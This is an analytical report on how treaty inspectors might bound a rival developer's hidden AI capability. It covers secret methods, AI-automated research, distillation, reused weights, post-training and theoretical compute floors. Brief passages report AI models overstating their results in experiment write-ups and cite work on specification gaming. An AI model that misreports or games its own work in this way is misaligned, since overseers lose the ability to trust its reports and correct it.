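AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) recounts how a hacker with no known link to any government got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. Such leaks help competitors and spies more than they help treaty inspectors, who may never hear of them. But they shorten a secretive developer's lead once someone uses the leaked information to improve methods that other developers know about.

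### How a state could keep a lead for longer

RAND sets out five levels of protection for methods. The lower levels are ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The highest level is meant to protect against the most serious operations by the most capable states, which RAND envisions as 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Researchers at this level work only in shielded, isolated buildings, belong to a single compartment, need approval to travel to risky places, and may have to live on site.

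Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined company whose new training recipe needs much less compute than its competitors use. A researcher on the data team wants to know how the recipe depends on the mix of training text. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At the highest level, the researcher doesn't know who works on training. Two people inside the training compartment summarize only what the data team needs, a security officer checks the summary, and staff deliver it on a removable drive.

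These rules would slow research down, because AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas and the top level forbids anyone to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection would be burdensome but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. A company that needs to recruit staff and ship products might well decide they aren't, while a state, which has its own vetting system and secure buildings, could decide they are. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that such protection "could plausibly" stop most top-priority operations. If the inspector's government can mount such operations, its spies have some chance of learning what the declaration leaves out.

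The clearest cases of governments keeping technical ideas secret for years come from cryptography. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out that two people could communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Outside government, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman arrived at essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ did not acknowledge its work until 1997, but its lead over outsiders had lasted about six years on the idea and four on the method.

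A second lead lasted longer, about 16 years. By 1974 the IBM team designing DES, which became the American encryption standard, knew of differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack a cipher by tracking how small changes in a message alter the encrypted result. IBM kept the technique secret after discussions with the National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. They noticed that DES resisted the attack unusually well, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of its designers, explained why. The evidence had been public in the design of DES since the 1970s, but outsiders could not interpret it without knowing the technique.

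AI methods would probably be harder to hide for as long as GCHQ hid its cryptographic methods. A cryptographer can test an idea with pencil and paper, but testing whether an AI idea works at scale means training models, which takes compute, engineers and many failed attempts. The public research community in AI is also far larger than the one in cryptography was in the 1970s, so rediscovery should come sooner. Early discovery doesn't always bring an advantage either, since GCHQ made little practical use of its methods before outsiders published theirs. Still, the precedents show that a good idea can stay secret for more than a year. If progress runs at 3.5× a year, a four-year lead like the one Cocks gave GCHQ would amount to a factor of 150.

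### Whether AI-run research could open a lead quickly

Everything so far assumes that a secretive developer's methods improve at about the same pace as everyone else's. AI systems that do research could break that assumption. Suppose one developer's research runs s times as fast as the public field's for m months. It gains (s − 1) × m months of lead, worth

r^((s − 1) × m/12)

If methods normally improve 10× a year, a developer that does research at twice the normal speed for six months gains a 3.2× lead over developers working at normal speed. At five times the normal speed, the lead is 100×. The lead comes only from the difference in speed, so if every developer has the same AI tools, methods improve faster everywhere and nobody gains a lead from the tools, although each month of secrecy then gives a larger lead.

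AI systems already do some of this work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, and that the model post-trained Luna on its own from a fairly vague instruction. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June 2026 that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

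In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, then gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8×. This was a small pilot on one well-defined engineering task, so it doesn't mean that research as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. But comparing people who have different models is relevant to a developer whose model is better than any its competitors can use. AI Frontiers argues that firms have a growing incentive to keep such a model to themselves, because selling access to a capable research model gives competitors the same help.

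Inventing a better training method is a harder test, and closer to what the inspector fears. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that asked leading models to match SDPO, a recent human invention they had never seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had prior knowledge of SDPO and still didn't fully solve the task.

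The result is evidence against a sudden lead produced by those models working alone, though it covers only one invention. It is weaker evidence about human researchers working with AI, or about models that a developer hasn't released. Other tests point the other way. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly trimmed the training schedule of an existing solution, while Fable introduced new ideas. Fable's gain may not be in compute efficiency, because better use of the chips can shorten training without changing the number of operations. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are becoming stronger and harder to measure.

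Tadepalli asked whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers, a process he calls a software intelligence explosion. In his model, this requires fast enough growth in both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets done per unit of compute. If AI can't do some essential tasks, progress is limited by how fast humans can do them. If AI can do more tasks but needs as much compute for each as before, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread across more work.

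Tadepalli then set the model's inputs using data on recent progress. On his central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The acceleration needs at least 2, and the 95% interval runs from well below that threshold to well above it. The explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence and the data come from past conditions. The explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

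An inspector can't convert Tadepalli's result directly into an estimate of a developer's lead, because it concerns the efficiency of running AI models, not of training them. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Epoch AI finds that most compute spending at AI developers goes to experiments, so thousands of automated researchers with few chips to test their ideas might make little progress. But his model also doesn't account for AI that is better than the best human researchers at judging which ideas to try, which could make a lead open faster than he estimates.

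Some writers on AI risk add that such an acceleration could happen in secret. A small group of people could direct thousands of AI systems doing the research, so few humans would be able to leak it. The developer can confine these systems to its own premises, read everything they write and erase their memories. Most of the data centres would already exist. If the acceleration lasted only a few months, outsiders might not have time to notice and respond.

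Critics reply that companies need customers and investors, that employees leak, and that data centres are visible from space. They also doubt that progress would jump, and expect any developer that pulled ahead to face strong competitors. The need for customers and investors would do little to constrain a state programme, which has public money and no products to sell. The point about data centres is stronger, because running AI researchers and testing their ideas takes a great deal of compute, and a developer under inspection would have to explain what its chips were doing. Even so, the inspector could not tell from the amount of activity how good the resulting method was. Shlegeris expects the gap between insiders and outsiders to shrink in the near term, as competition pushes companies to release models sooner, and then perhaps to grow sharply if one company's AI starts to speed up its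 own research.

### Lead sizes and their outside signs

A rival will not report its hidden lead, so an inspector has to judge from signs which conditions hold in the rival's country. Most of these signs show that a developer is trying to keep secrets, but they are weak evidence that it has any worth keeping. All the factors below are relative to the best public methods and use a rate of 10× a year unless the table gives another.

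| Lead | Factor | Assumption | Possible outside sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.6× | Staff talk, publish and change jobs as they do at companies now | Rumours, then similar results from competitors |
| 7 to 10 months | 3.8–6.8× | A developer holds back a finished model or a new training method, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and o1 | Researchers stop publishing on a subject; a large training run ends and no product follows |
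| 1 year | 10× | Strict compartments work, and few people leave | Travel limits, housing on site, shielded buildings, well-known researchers missing from conferences |
| 4 years | 150× at 3.5× a year | A state holds an idea that outsiders are slow to rediscover, as GCHQ did | Perhaps none; possibly an odd design choice that nobody can yet explain |
| 24 months, gained in 6 | 100× | AI runs research at five times the public pace, with enough compute for experiments | Heavy data-centre use with few customers; research hiring falls while computing grows |

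## Capability that comes from outside the declared training run

A rival with no secret methods can still have a better model than its declared compute suggests. It can train on the outputs of a stronger model or start from weights that another developer trained. It can also add a final stage of training that takes little compute, or let the finished model compute for longer on each answer. None of this makes the declaration false, because an ordinary count of the rival's own run leaves out the compute used to train other developers' models and everything that happens after that run ends. In the formula capability = f(E × C), each of these methods looks like a higher efficiency factor, E.

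### Learning from a stronger model

Ordinary training corrects a model's prediction towards the one token that actually came next. In distillation, the target is a stronger model's whole list of probabilities:

ordinary loss = −log(student's probability for the actual next token)

distillation loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability), summed over all possible tokens

If the teacher rates "sofa" nearly as likely as "couch", the student learns from one sentence what might otherwise take many. A rival that can only query a commercial model usually doesn't see these probabilities, so it trains on the model's written answers as ordinary text. These answers are a form of synthetic data, though most people call training on them distillation too.

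DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, is an early measured example of distillation. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Epoch AI describes this as a thirty- to forty-fold saving, which slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, since an ordinary model with 97% of BERT's performance would also have needed less compute than BERT. More importantly, the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and people who count a small model's compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from.

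In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained teacher and student models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the student's loss. When they counted the teacher's training compute, ordinary training always gave a lower loss than distillation for the same total compute. Distillation was more efficient only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only while the student's own training compute stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. On this evidence, a developer saves compute through distillation by using a teacher that someone else has already trained.

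Newer cases show that the saving depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller Qwen models. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 94.3% on the MATH competition problems, against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, against 71.5%. A 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. For broad capability, it guesses that the saving is several-fold, probably less than tenfold.

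For the developer that declared 10^25 FLOP, a fivefold gain from distillation would raise the central estimate from 1.74 to 2.01, and DistilBERT's 33-fold gain would raise it to 2.33, just under the treaty limit of 2.40. The central estimate already includes part of this gain, because typical developers distil to some extent. The distillation would not be noticeable in the declared total, because training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4 billion tokens, enough to distil R1, takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of that total.

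### How much distillation explains

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of using distillation to extract billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the data. A truthful compute declaration could similarly omit what went into producing the data.

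China objected the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Its Commerce Ministry had already rejected a similar charge about Moonshot's model Kimi K3, in a statement CSET archived as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, and had argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

Some researchers accept that distillation is common but think its effect is smaller than the agencies suggest. Beren Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls the effect "oversold". Millidge, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues that a stronger model's outputs give the student a start, but the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees and thinks distillation matters less as developers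 do more reinforcement learning. Lambert also doubts that Claude Fable 5 had any effect on Kimi K3, given the timing. The agencies, however, say Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3.

The advisory gives better evidence of how much the companies copied than of how much copying helped them. It lists which models they queried and for what purpose, but doesn't measure how much worse their own models would have been without copying. Some of its dates are also confusing. It lists GPT-5 among the teacher models for R1, but R1 came out months before GPT-5, so the claim could apply only to later versions of R1. The volume of copying is also a poor measure of its effect. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by Moonshot and over 13 million by MiniMax, but concludes that DeepSeek's use was too small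 to matter for its next model.

DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributes the difference to better design, including a mixture-of-experts architecture and lower-precision arithmetic. The agencies attribute it to data distilled from American models. The same compute figure can fit either explanation. Whichever is right for DeepSeek, an inspector setting an upper bound has to allow for the most that distillation could have added.

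### Whether the teacher is a ceiling

If a student model learns by imitating its teacher, it should stop improving once it has caught up. The capability a rival could gain this way would then be roughly limited to that of the best model it could have learned from, which an inspector can often test directly. Epoch AI makes the related point that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't give access to higher ones.

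Some models trained by distillation outperform their teachers. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student model attempts a task itself and learns from the probabilities the teacher would have given at each step. On simulated household tasks, a small Gemma model started with a 16.5% success rate, compared with its teacher's 68.9%. The student reached 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued.

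A simple example in the paper shows how a student model can temporarily outperform its teacher. Suppose a task requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it completes 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%, of tasks. The student gets one right 99% of the time and the other 10%, so it completes 9.9%. If training the student to imitate the teacher improves the weak decision faster than it worsens the strong one, the student is good at both for a while, and its success rate peaks at 82%. Further imitation lowers its accuracy on the strong decision to the teacher's level, and its success rate falls to 69%.

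Zhong and colleagues also tried a modified method that stops the teacher from overriding choices that worked. With it, the Gemma student scored 88.9%, 20 points above its teacher. But this method requires information about whether each attempt succeeded, which the teacher doesn't supply. The students had also practised these kinds of task, while the teachers were off-the-shelf models. With ordinary distillation, the two students finished with averages of 53.3% and 56.0% over three benchmarks, compared with 52.2% and 56.0% for their teachers. So the teacher's score was a fairly good upper limit for plain imitation, though the experiments covered only small students and text-based tasks.

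Many student models never come close to the capability of the strongest model available to imitate. Busbridge and colleagues found that making a teacher better can eventually make its student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which the best-performing teacher was the least effective at teaching. The strongest available model is therefore a generous limit on what imitation can achieve, which is acceptable in an upper bound.

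It is harder to put an upper limit on the capability of a rival with several teacher models, because it can learn mathematics from one and programming from another and end up better overall than either. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) provides a partial check. It reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but ranked just below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on an independent index. If Fable 5 was in fact one of K3's teachers, these results fit a limit on the student's general score much better than a limit on each ability.

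Further training is the most serious problem for the ceiling. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The signal comes from the checker, so the student isn't limited to its teacher's level. Millidge points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 this way without starting from any distilled reasoning examples. After distillation, the teacher's score shows where the rival's own training may have started. How much the model improved from there again depends on the rival's efficiency.

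The ceiling may also be too high to be useful. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale, so a rival that can learn from it has a teacher well above the treaty limit of 2.40. The teacher rule could show compliance only if every model the rival could learn from were below the limit and the rival did little training of its own afterwards.

### Starting from someone else's weights

A developer can take a model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, and continue training them instead of imitating the model. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, an American coding company, has said it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* gathers second-hand accounts of Chinese developers building on DeepSeek's open model in the same way.

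Suppose a rival downloads Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and trains it for another 10^25 FLOP. If the rival declares only the operations it ran itself, it reports 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 4.8 × 10^25 in total. If it adds only 10^24 FLOP, the true total is 39 times the declared one.

Capability gained by building on another developer's weights is easier to cap than capability gained through distillation. The original developer used a definite amount of compute, and if the weights are public, the inspector can download the model and test it without estimating how efficiently that compute was used. The inspector then has to bound only the capability added by the rival's further training. This approach would fail if the weights were stolen, since the inspector might not know which model to test.

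Training compute is harder to count when a developer combines several models. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, joined into one mixture-of-experts model. The total is 10^26 FLOP. They recommend counting only the largest model's 10^25 FLOP, because joining models mostly pools abilities that already exist, but they concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. An inspector who wants an upper bound should therefore use the total.

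### Post-training

A careful declaration includes post-training, but post-training can add a lot of capability with relatively few operations. The gains already cited are about tenfold for early reasoning models and 5 to 30 times for other single techniques, though the 5-to-30 range comes from rough calculations.

Training a model further after its declared run often takes very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers added about 1% to the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. They also examine Tülu 405B, an open model built on Llama, whose developers trained it to prefer the better of two answers. That stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, and raised an average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. On a narrower task, fine-tuning on synthetic mathematics problems raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score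 on a school-level test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute.

DeepSeek-R1 gained a lot of capability from a modest addition of compute. Post-training took about 20% of its total compute, adding a quarter to the compute used before it. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in all and guesses that OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched, took ten times as much. On the calibration curve, a quarter more compute adds about 0.04 to the capability score, while ten times the compute adds 0.39. Capabilities across the field also rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. For example, GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute.

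No one has established a firm limit on how much capability post-training can add. It seems to need a sufficiently capable base model, and small models that do well on one benchmark after fine-tuning tend to lack the flexibility of larger ones. But the size of model required has fallen as methods have improved. Multiplying the published gains together could overstate the total, since two techniques that each save tenfold in compute may fix the same weakness. Inspectors also face a timing problem, because a rival can keep the weights it declared this year and apply next year's post-training methods to them with very little additional compute.

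### Computation when the model is used

A finished model can do better if it spends more computation on each answer. It can reason at length, search through possible next steps, or produce many answers and keep the best. The last method is the simplest to quantify. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and something can recognise a correct answer, then

chance of success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

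A model that has a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty independent attempts, with no additional training compute. This improvement depends on a checker that can identify a correct answer, so it is more relevant to software, where a program can test the result, than to tasks where mistakes are hard to spot. Repeated attempts don't help with problems the model never solves.

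No comparable figure exists for general capability. The tenfold gain of the early reasoning models already includes some of the effect of using more computation on every question, because post-training taught them to reason for longer.

The rival's supply of chips limits how much capability it can gain by using more computation when it runs a model. *The Closing Window* points out that if reaching dangerous capability this way takes a very large amount of computation, only big clusters could supply it, and inspectors may already be monitoring those. But it also notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so a small, unmonitored site could easily make fifty attempts at one problem.

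### What a broader count would capture

A treaty could require a rival to declare more than its own training operations. Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP of search, and training on the result took about 10^11 FLOP. Leaving out the search would therefore omit more than 99% of the computation.

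Their rule excludes reusable synthetic data, and it counts a teacher's computation during distillation but not the teacher's own training. Both exclusions are practical, because a developer may generate a hundred answers and keep one, and a single training dataset may come from 17 models, many of whose compute is undisclosed. But leaving out the teacher's training omits most of the compute that matters for an upper bound.

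| Route | What a broader count could add | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and synthetic data | The teacher's training, and the computation that produced its outputs | Teachers that the inspector can't identify |
| Self-play | The search or play that produced the training examples | Little |
| Reused weights | The original developer's training compute | How efficiently that developer used it |
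| Post-training | Its own operations, usually a small share | Nearly all of the gain |
| Computation at use | Nothing, if the count stops when training ends | All of the gain |

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation had no advantage over ordinary training when the teacher's full compute was included, which supports counting that compute toward a distilled model's total. They measured loss in fairly small models, so extending this to frontier models is an assumption. If the teacher in the worked case took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the rival's total becomes 5.1 × 10^26. With typical methods, that would produce a score of about 2.40, right at the treaty limit.

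Broadening the count of training compute can't capture the gain from post-training, because the total already includes those operations and the gain comes from how well the developer used them. Accounting for the computation used to run models requires a different kind of declaration, covering how many chips the rival has for running them and how much computation it uses on each task.

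## Whether any ceiling on efficiency holds whatever the rival has invented

To guess a rival's efficiency, an inspector has so far needed to know something about its methods, its secrecy or the models it could copy. A limit that required none of this knowledge would be far more useful. It would be a floor, the least compute with which any method, known or unknown, could reach a given capability. A rival that trained from scratch and truthfully declared less compute than the floor could not have reached that capability.

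### Enough compute and the least compute

Researchers have published several estimates of the compute needed for very capable AI. Most of them give an amount that would be enough, but the minimum could be anywhere below it.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach is an estimate of this kind. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) start from the premise that if an expert judge can't tell a model's work from a human professional's, the model must be at least as competent as the professional. They measure the quality of the imitation by how much work the judge has to see before confidently telling the two apart. For example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, because most games end sooner.

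For text, this measure depends on the model's loss. Write δ for the average gap per token between the model's loss and the lowest loss possible. An ideal judge who wants to be 90% sure needs about

tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / δ

A human judge needs more tokens, perhaps 53 times as many according to the median guess in Epoch AI's forecasting model. For AI that could transform the economy, the model's middle value is about 21,000 tokens, chosen with the length of a scientific paper in mind. That requires δ to fall to about 0.0044, which takes roughly 10^35 FLOP under the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law.

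With the methods of 2022, 10^35 FLOP might be enough to imitate scientists almost perfectly. But a developer doesn't have to imitate anyone. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that a program can be very good at Go while playing nothing like a person. Epoch AI calls this estimate a "soft upper bound" on the compute required, because someone may find a more efficient method. An inspector who mistook 10^35 for a minimum would conclude that a rival at 10^26 FLOP had a billion times too little compute, which the calculation doesn't support.

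The same forecasting model does cap the total gain that better algorithms could bring after 2023. The default cap came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff and has a median of about five orders of magnitude, with an 80% range of roughly two to twelve. A gain of five orders of magnitude would raise the score of the developer that declared 10^25 FLOP from an uncorrected 1.55 to about 3.5, far above the treaty limit of 2.40.

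### What a lifetime of learning shows

The human brain is the best evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave a probability of under 10% that more than 10^21 is required.

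Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, multiplies the middle figure by 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's plausible range turns this into 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and his figure of 10^21 operations a second would make it 10^30.

If the estimate is right, some way of learning reaches human ability with about that much computation, but a better way might need much less. Carlsmith says that none of his methods directly gives the minimum. One of them uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the least energy needed to erase a bit of information. Combined with the brain's energy supply, it limits how many operations the brain could be performing, so this method also gives an amount of computation that should be enough.

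One objection is that evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, and counting evolution's search could make the total compute enormous. But evolution could pass on its results only through the genome, which holds at most about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, according to Forethought. By comparison, *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte. Evolution's search is also more like the research that finds a training method than like the training run itself, and a declaration of one run leaves that research out. The objection is a good reason to doubt that a rival could find a method as good as the brain's, but it doesn't show that such a method would need a large declared run.

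Another objection is that brains and chips are very different. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has all the memory and communication speed it needs, which may not be true of real chips. Neuroscience is also a weak foundation for precise numbers. When he wrote, nobody had built a simulation of the worm *C. elegans* that behaved like the real animal across many situations, although it has only 302 neurons and researchers had known its wiring diagram since 1986. These doubts make it less certain that 10^24 FLOP is enough, but they don't show that any smaller amount is too little.

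The brain could also be far from the best possible learner. Forethought lists ways to beat it: more and better data, faster signals, learning rules that update the whole network at once, and copies that share what they know directly. Multiplying its guesses for these gives an improvement over the brain of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, which it lowers to 4 to 10 because some gains may overlap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also puts the limit far beyond the brain and estimates that language models currently learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do.

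The largest item on Forethought's list is doubtful because it relies on applying the Chinchilla law to the brain. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, at one a second. By the Chinchilla law, that is far too little data for its size, and a model with a better balance of size and data could match it with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less compute. Under the same formula, that model would have at most a few hundred million parameters and be trained on about 8 billion tokens with 10^19 FLOP. Real language models of that size are nowhere near human ability, so the law probably doesn't apply to brains. The other items on the list still come to at least a factor of several hundred, but that figure is also guesswork.

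### Scaling laws describe the methods people have tried

The Chinchilla scaling law doesn't supply a floor that holds for every type of model, because the constants that describe how quickly loss falls as compute grows come from one type of model and one dataset. An inspector who carefully fitted a scaling law to LSTMs in 2016 would have predicted later LSTMs well but been wrong about Transformers by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, according to the estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

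Later changes to the Transformer have hardly altered how fast loss falls with compute, so the current scaling law may last for a while, but this extrapolates from one family of methods. A scaling law also includes a constant for the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. This constant limits how well any model can predict the text, but it doesn't show how much compute a model needs to approach that limit or what else the model might learn to do.

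### Limits from data and information

Learning theory does offer proofs. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses a standard kind of result, in which the avoidable error after N examples can't fall faster than

error ≥ c × N^(−r)

Here c is a positive constant, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how smooth the pattern is and how many dimensions it has. If r is 1/2, halving the error takes at least four times as many examples. If r is 1/10, it takes at least about a thousand times as many. Nobody knows the value of r for the skills a treaty would restrict.

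A deeper problem is that such a result shows only that, for any method, some pattern in the assumed class is this hard to learn. The rival only has to learn the patterns in the actual world, which may be easier. According to no-free-lunch theorems, if nothing is assumed about structure, r can be arbitrarily close to zero and learning becomes hopeless. Language models do learn, so the world has structure they can use. The inspector still doesn't know how much more of that structure a better method could use, which was the original question.

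A cruder argument requires no assumptions about the world. A developer training from scratch has to compute each of the model's weights at least once. A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10^12 bits, and one operation on 32-bit numbers produces at most 32 bits, so training takes at least 2.5 × 10^11 operations. That minimum holds for any model of that size, but a declaration of 10^25 FLOP is 40 trillion times larger. A more compact model would have a lower minimum.

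### The cost of testing a new method

Even if a much better method exists, a developer has to find it and check that it works. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett of the Direct Approach), estimated how much compute this took for 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they computed the same result more efficiently. About half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2.

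These totals leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, which could use a lot of compute. Josephson reports that DeepSeek's most effective changes work best at scale, so a small test might have understated their benefit. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required has also grown 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the median requirement would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

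On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, and Barnett says his figures aren't lower bounds on what the innovations required. A rival can also adopt methods that others have already tested. Most importantly, the compute needed for experiments limits how quickly a developer finds better methods, but not how good the next one could be. A declaration of the final training run also wouldn't include those experiments.

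### What these limits would allow

The table takes each argument as if it gave a real limit and shows what a rival could still do.

| Argument | What kind it is | At 10^22 FLOP | At 10^24 FLOP | At 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s | Existence case | 4 months of a brain's activity | 30 years | 3,000 years |
| Chinchilla scaling law | Extrapolation from 2022 methods | Text that a human judge would spot after about 200 tokens | About 400 tokens | About 900 tokens |
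| Computing a terabyte of weights | Proof | No useful restriction | No useful restriction | No useful restriction |
| Testing new methods | Extrapolation from published research | 250 times the Transformer paper's experiments | 25,000 times | 2.5 million times |

The scaling law looks the most restrictive, but it is the least applicable to an unknown method. The bound from learning theory isn't in the table because it can't be calculated without values for c and r.

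Suppose the inspector assumes that no method can learn more efficiently than a brain. The evidence doesn't justify an assumption that strict, and even this one permits human-level ability at 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 times that much compute, the developer in the worked case declared 10 times as much, and Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times as much. A treaty limit of 2.40 corresponds to tasks that take a skilled person about 72 minutes, and human professionals routinely complete much longer ones. The brain-based ceiling therefore couldn't rule out that any of these developers had exceeded the limit.

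With the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range, the line drops to 10^22 FLOP, which a single A100 chip could perform in about a year. This does not make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP likely to match a human professional, since existing methods are much less efficient than people. But an inspector who wants a guarantee has to allow for that possibility, and then almost every serious developer is above the line.

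### Why very small runs can still be ruled out

Forethought allows for large gains in the capability a fixed amount of compute can produce, but it expects much less room for reaching the same capability with ever less compute. As an example, it says nobody could train a human-level general AI with the compute GPT-4 uses for one forward pass, a single run of data through the model. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a pass on one token takes about 8 × 10^11 operations, enough to train a million-parameter model on a text the length of a novel. It is hard to see how so little computation could extract what a general AI needs to know, though this isn't a proof.

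Past progress at small scales extends the argument to somewhat larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that all the improvements it considered between 2012 and 2023 gave less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, compared with the 22,000-fold gain usually quoted for the period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 8 months on the usual estimate. Nearly all of that gain at fixed compute came from the switch to Transformers.

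In the running example, the reference method needs 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP to reach the treaty limit of 2.40. To reach it with 10^18 FLOP, less than an hour's work for one A100, a developer would have to be 1.6 billion times as efficient. That would take 33 years if efficiency doubled every 13 months, and nine if it grew 10× a year. With 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to be 160,000 times as efficient, which would take 19 years at the slower pace and about five at the faster one.

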